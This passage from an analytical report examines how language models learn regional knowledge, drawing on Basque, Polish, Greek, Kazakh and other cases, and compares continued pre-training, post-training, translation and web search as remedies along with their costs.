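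The gains also varied a lot by subject. In English, the 70B model gained 30.8 points on local questions about the Basque language and literature, which put it level with GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the best models in the test. It gained 21.8 points on local cinema and television, but only 3.7 on local geography and history. Each category has about 300 questions, so a change that small could be noise. Basque news presumably mentions Basque writers and television programmes far more often than English text does, while a town's location or the date of a battle is more likely to be in English reference works already.

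A better general model helped almost as much. Llama 3 70B, Meta's next generation after Llama 2, scored 59.6% on the local questions in English and 84.7% on the global ones. These scores are about 10 and 7 points higher than Llama 2's, with no special effort for Basque. GPT-4 Turbo scored 72.2% on the local questions, well above Latxa. Both newer models may have seen more Basque text than Llama 2 did, but their developers have not published the training data, so these results neither support nor weaken the missing-text explanation.

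### The trade between local and global knowledge

Continued pre-training changes the weights that hold what a model already knows, so the model can lose some of that knowledge. On global questions asked in English, Latxa 7B lost 11.1 points, the 13B model 2.9 and the 70B model 4.1. The 70B figure includes a gain of 9.7 points in language and literature. In each of the other seven categories, the model lost between 2.8 and 9.7 points, about 6 on average.

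People who ask in Basque do not face this trade-off. Latxa 70B answered 72.2% of the global questions correctly in Basque, up from 54.2% before the Basque training, and the 7B model also improved. Llama 2 had already learned many of these facts but could not process Basque well enough to use them. Switching to Latxa would therefore improve answers on every subject for a Basque school but worsen them on most subjects for an English-speaking user.

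The loss of general skill may also depend on when training stops. *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025) added culturally specific examples to the training data of a model that answers questions about pictures. The model's general skill fell at first, then recovered to slightly above where it had started, and its scores on cultural benchmarks rose by 5.0% on average. Questions about pictures differ from trivia, though, and the smallest text models may not have the capacity to recover in the same way.

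### Regional models since Latxa

Zhang and colleagues used their method for separating local knowledge from general command of a language to test five models that developers had adapted to one language. They compared each model with the average for general models in the same language. Positive numbers in the table mean the model did better in the local language than in English. On this scale, a gap of 0.75 means that if a model gets a question right half the time in English, it has a 68% chance of getting it right in the local language.

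| Adapted model | Language | Gap on local questions | Same gap, general models | Gap after subtracting language ability | Same, general models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krikri 8B | Greek | 0.39 | −0.26 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Meltemi 7B | Greek | 0.48 | −0.26 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Bielik-Minitron 7B | Polish | 0.75 | 0.11 | 1.16 | 0.76 |
| PersianMind | Persian | 0.14 | −0.04 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| AceGPT-v2 8B | Arabic | 0.31 | −0.05 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

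All five models answered local questions better in the local language than in English, while general models mostly did better in English. After the subtraction, the Greek and Polish models still had a larger advantage than general models, but the Persian and Arabic models did not. Zhang and colleagues infer that adaptation added local knowledge to the Greek and Polish models, and mainly improved the Persian and Arabic models' command of the language.

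The gaps cannot fully support that inference, because a gap between two languages also changes when the model gets worse in English. On global questions, the gap between Llama 2 7B's Basque and English scores narrowed by 24.8 points after the Basque training, and 11.1 of those points came from the fall in English. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the adapted models with the original models, so some of the Greek and Polish advantage may come from worse English scores. With one or two models per language, it is also hard to separate the effect of the language from that of one team's data.

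Covering many languages may dilute the benefit. As described earlier, models from China, the United Arab Emirates and France had a larger local-language advantage in their home language than other models did. Two models built to cover many European languages had no such extra advantage. Their remaining advantage in French, Polish, Dutch and Greek was 0.64, the same as for models from elsewhere. This evidence comes from only two models, but it fits the warning by Miranda and colleagues about spreading a model's capacity over many languages. They note that regional models may cover 10 to 20 languages.

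A small French comparison in *MSQA*, the short-answer test with locally sourced questions, gives a similar result. CroissantLLM, a French-oriented model with 1.7 billion weights, scored 13.1% on the 84 French questions, and Qwen3, a general model of the same size, scored 3.6%. That is about 11 right answers against 3. The two models differ in many other ways, and there were no global questions in French to check whether CroissantLLM was just better at French.

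Some developers do most of the regional adaptation in post-training. Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Aya*, pre-trained a model with 3.35 billion weights on 70 languages. They then released one version with post-training balanced across all the languages and three versions specialised for groups of regions, together covering Africa, South Asia, West Asia, Asia-Pacific and Europe. They report strong translation and good writing in many languages.

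Tiny Aya's regional knowledge looks weak, though. In INCLUDE-2.0, the four versions that Romanou and colleagues tested did little better than guessing. Chen and Jumelet also found that, among models with up to nine billion weights, Tiny Aya's command of grammar was skewed towards the languages with the most text, and that it underperformed in languages with little or a moderate amount. It may have too few weights to store many local facts in 70 languages. The INCLUDE-2.0 average covers 91 languages, so it could hide a gain in the regions that each specialised version serves. But all four versions share the same pre-training, where a model learns most of its facts.

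Training small models on one language from the start has not given them broad knowledge either. *SozKZ* (2026) describes models trained only on Kazakh text, with 50 to 600 million weights, a size that leaves little room for facts in any language. They beat multilingual models several times their size at sorting texts by topic, but could not compete with the best multilingual models on tasks that need knowledge.

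### Polish models and pictures of Poland

In *Benchmark PUMA*, published in October 2026, the Polish blogger Marcin Wilkowski (2026) argues from a new test of Polish culture that tuning a model to the Polish context is not enough. He suggests building specialised models for Polish administration, research and heritage instead. The paper that presents the test does not draw that conclusion, and its results are consistent with a milder one.

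For *PUMA* (Dadas, Perełkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), six native speakers wrote 900 tasks that involve pictures, recordings or documents. The picture tasks test knowledge of Poland. For example, a model must identify the ruler who minted a coin or name the traditional soups in photographs. The document tasks mostly test whether a model can read and process a page in Polish. None of the tasks are multiple choice, and a model gets a point only if its answer meets all the criteria.

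The Polish models in the test, LLaVA-Bielik and LLaVA-PLLuM, each combine a Polish language model with a component that processes images. The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over three categories of 100 tasks each.

| Model | Pictures of Polish life, history and geography | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bielik 11B | 12.3% | 1.7% |
| LLaVA-PLLuM 12B | 16.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9.3% | 45.0% |
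| Gemma 4 31B | 38.3% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.7% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 81.0% |

Over all six categories, the Polish models averaged 7.0% and 9.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 82.2%. The Polish models were furthest behind on documents, which require little knowledge of Poland. On the pictures, both scored higher than Qwen3.5 9B, a general model of similar size, though only PLLuM's lead is clearly larger than chance would produce. Dadas and colleagues describe the Polish models as among the first of their kind for Polish, so they probably score low partly because they process images poorly.

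PUMA doesn't test the same model with and without Polish training, so it can't show that such training falls short. It does show that a small model with Polish training knows far less than a frontier model with no special focus on Poland, at least when the model first has to recognise something in a picture. GPT-5.5's score slightly understates its knowledge because it refused 11 of the 300 picture tasks. OpenAI's models often declined to identify people or works of art, including historical ones.

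### How Basque facts reached English

Latxa learned Basque facts from Basque text and could use most of them in English. After correction for guessing, the 70B model answered about 44% of the local questions in English and 47% in Basque. Gaber and colleagues found almost no such transfer with invented facts, in models whose two languages shared no tokens. Both results are probably right, so the disagreement probably comes from differences between the experiments.

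One hypothesis is that facts transfer between languages through shared names. Basque and English use the same alphabet, and the translators of BertaQA followed Wikipedia for Basque names where they could. "Julian Retegi" and "Obabakoak", the title of a novel, look the same in a Basque newspaper and in the English question. The subject, and often the answer, therefore has the same tokens in both languages. Shared names may also explain why Blum and colleagues found far more transfer than Gaber and colleagues did.

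The Basque scores weakly support this. In the society and traditions category, Latxa scored 7 to 8 points higher on local questions in Basque than in English at all three sizes. For the 70B model, the difference in the other categories ranged from −1.0 to 3.0 points. Questions about customs probably depend more on ordinary words, which Basque and English do not share, than questions about people and places do. But Etxaniz and colleagues did not sort the questions by whether the answer is a name, and their example question from the category is about the names of organisations.

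The adapted models' results in Zhang and colleagues' test count against the hypothesis that a shared alphabet is enough to make local knowledge available in English. Under that hypothesis, a Polish model's local knowledge should be about as available in English as in Polish, and a Greek or Arabic model's should not. But the Polish model had the largest local-language advantage of the five (1.16), and the Arabic model had the smallest (0.54). A similar subtraction on Latxa 70B's scores gives only about 0.17.

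Some of the gap between the Polish and Basque figures probably comes from differences in the questions. All of BertaQA's questions were originally written in Basque, whereas Zhang and colleagues mixed questions translated in opposite directions, which can inflate the remainder, as explained earlier. The two models also differ in size by a factor of ten. The differences in the questions don't explain why the Polish figure is higher than the Arabic one, though, since all five adapted models were tested on the same kind of questions.

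Other differences could matter as much as names. Latxa started from a model that was already strong in English and then learned Basque, whereas Gaber and colleagues trained on both languages from the beginning. A fact in Basque news may also have appeared many times, and repetition alone can transfer a fact between languages. Nobody has counted how often the Basque text mentions the answers in BertaQA. A more direct test of the role of names would repeat the Basque training with every name respelled in another alphabet. If the English gains on local questions disappeared, that would suggest names caused most of them.

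### Looking the answer up

A model with a search engine can answer a question without having learned the relevant fact, provided that the search finds the fact and the model can use it. *MSQA* tested this by giving several models results from the same web-search system before they answered. The scores below come from its comparison of search with translation.

| How the model answered | Score |
|---|---|
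| In the original language, without search | 21.1 |
| In English translation, without search | 25.5 |
| In the original language, with search | 25.9 |
| In English translation, with search | 25.8 |

Search added 4.8 points in the original language and almost nothing in English. Translating the question helped nearly as much as searching. GPT-5.2 and ByteDance's small Doubao model gained 4 to 5 points from search, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 had answered 39.0% of the questions correctly in the main test, so the search experiment probably used harder questions or stricter conditions. The team left out Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the main test, because they could not connect it to the search system.

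*MSQA* gives two reasons for the small gains. Local facts often sit on poorly indexed pages, and models sometimes fail to use the evidence they receive. An audit found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 questions in other languages, so a search in English would rarely have found the answer. The facts were online, though, because question writers had to supply at least one web address for each question, and a separate check confirmed the answers against outside sources. The problem was therefore the standard search system or the models' use of its results, and a system that searched well in Thai or Malay might do much better. Results from one mid-2026 pipeline are also weak evidence of what frontier models with their own search tools can do.

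Some local answers are hard to find even for a person. Etxaniz and colleagues searched the web for 50 local questions that both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had got wrong. Of the 25 that they print in the main text of the paper, they found the answer easily for 7 and with difficulty for 10, which often meant several searches or a search in Basque. For the other 8 they found no answer. These include which district lies outside the Pettarra area of Soule and how many dance championships the northern Basque Country holds a year. Answers that had changed over time caused trouble, and so did questions containing "not", since a web page seldom lists what is absent. (One of the 8 "local" questions asks how many species of echidna there are, so the labels are not perfect.)

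A model also has to search when it needs to. In *MSQA*, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time on questions where they reported more than 90% confidence. A model that searches only when it reports low confidence would often fail to search when it should, so developers who want accurate answers to regional questions may have to make it search by default.

Translating the question into English takes fewer resources than more training or search, but it can lower accuracy when the model knows the local language well. Latxa 70B scored 64.9% on the local questions in Basque, 62.6% on professional English translations and 46.3% on automatic ones. For global questions, the drop from professional to automatic translation was half as large (73.6% to 65.5%). Automatic translation probably garbles Basque names and terms. The same problem may affect the English results in INCLUDE-2.0 to a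 lesser degree.

### What the remedies cost

Pre-training uses more computing than any other stage. Miranda and colleagues cite recent open models trained on about 6 trillion and 20 trillion tokens. Oji and colleagues trained their model further on 60 billion tokens of Persian text, which is 1% of the smaller figure, so continued pre-training on one language takes comparatively little computing. For most languages, the main difficulty is probably finding the text.

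Collecting local text can take considerable work, as it did in Kazakhstan. *ChatGPT's Kazakh Language Push Shows Why AI Must Go Beyond English* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that the Qazaq Tili association, which works with OpenAI, has built a Kazakh corpus of 14 billion tokens. More than 10 billion of them came from archives, museums, libraries and other sources, and the association first had to obtain permission. The material includes law, medicine, history, ethnography and children's content. Web crawls and search engines would presumably have missed much of it.

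The partners have also written a 500-question test of Kazakh history, traditions and culture. If OpenAI trains a model on the corpus and publishes its scores on this test from before and after, the comparison would resemble the Basque experiment at a much larger scale. The article gives no such scores. GPT-4o already did fairly well on Kazakh history in the first INCLUDE benchmark, so the gain may be larger on ethnography than on what schools teach.

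Adapting a model is also a recurring expense, because the corpus can be reused for the next model but the training has to be repeated. Latxa is Llama 2 adapted to Basque. Llama 3 70B soon came within about 3 points of Latxa 70B on local questions asked in English, and did much better on non-local ones. Supplying the text to large developers, as Qazaq Tili is doing, avoids the repeated training, but the result then depends on what those companies choose to do with the text.

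Post-training uses far less text, but people have to write or check the examples. At the rate paid for exam questions collected for INCLUDE-2.0, 100,000 local facts would cost $50,000 to $70,000 per language, and writing new examples would cost more. Teaching the facts only in English would save money but might not work, since most of the facts Wang and colleagues taught GPT-4o-mini in English did not carry over to Zulu. Post-training could be reasonable for a few hundred important facts, such as emergency numbers or the rules for a state benefit, but it is a poor way to teach a model about everyday life in a country.

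Search takes little work to set up, but it adds computation to every question because the model has to process the pages it retrieves. If a search returns 5,000 tokens, the model would process as many tokens over 2.8 million questions as the whole Kazakh corpus contains. Processing a token this way takes less computation than training on it, but a popular chatbot could reach that number of questions quickly. A page takes more computation in languages that the tokenizer splits into many pieces. However, search can supply current facts, such as speed limits and school fees, that become outdated in training text when the law changes.

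Search also needs an internet connection, and Miranda and colleagues point out that the countries with the most languages often have the least internet access. People there may depend on a model that runs on a phone, which in practice limits it to about eight billion weights. In the Basque experiment, added local text did the most harm to other knowledge in models of this size. The 7B model gained 6.2 points on local questions in English but lost 11.1 on global ones. It still improved on both in Basque, so the loss could be acceptable in a phone model for a single language community, but it would matter more in one that has to serve several languages.
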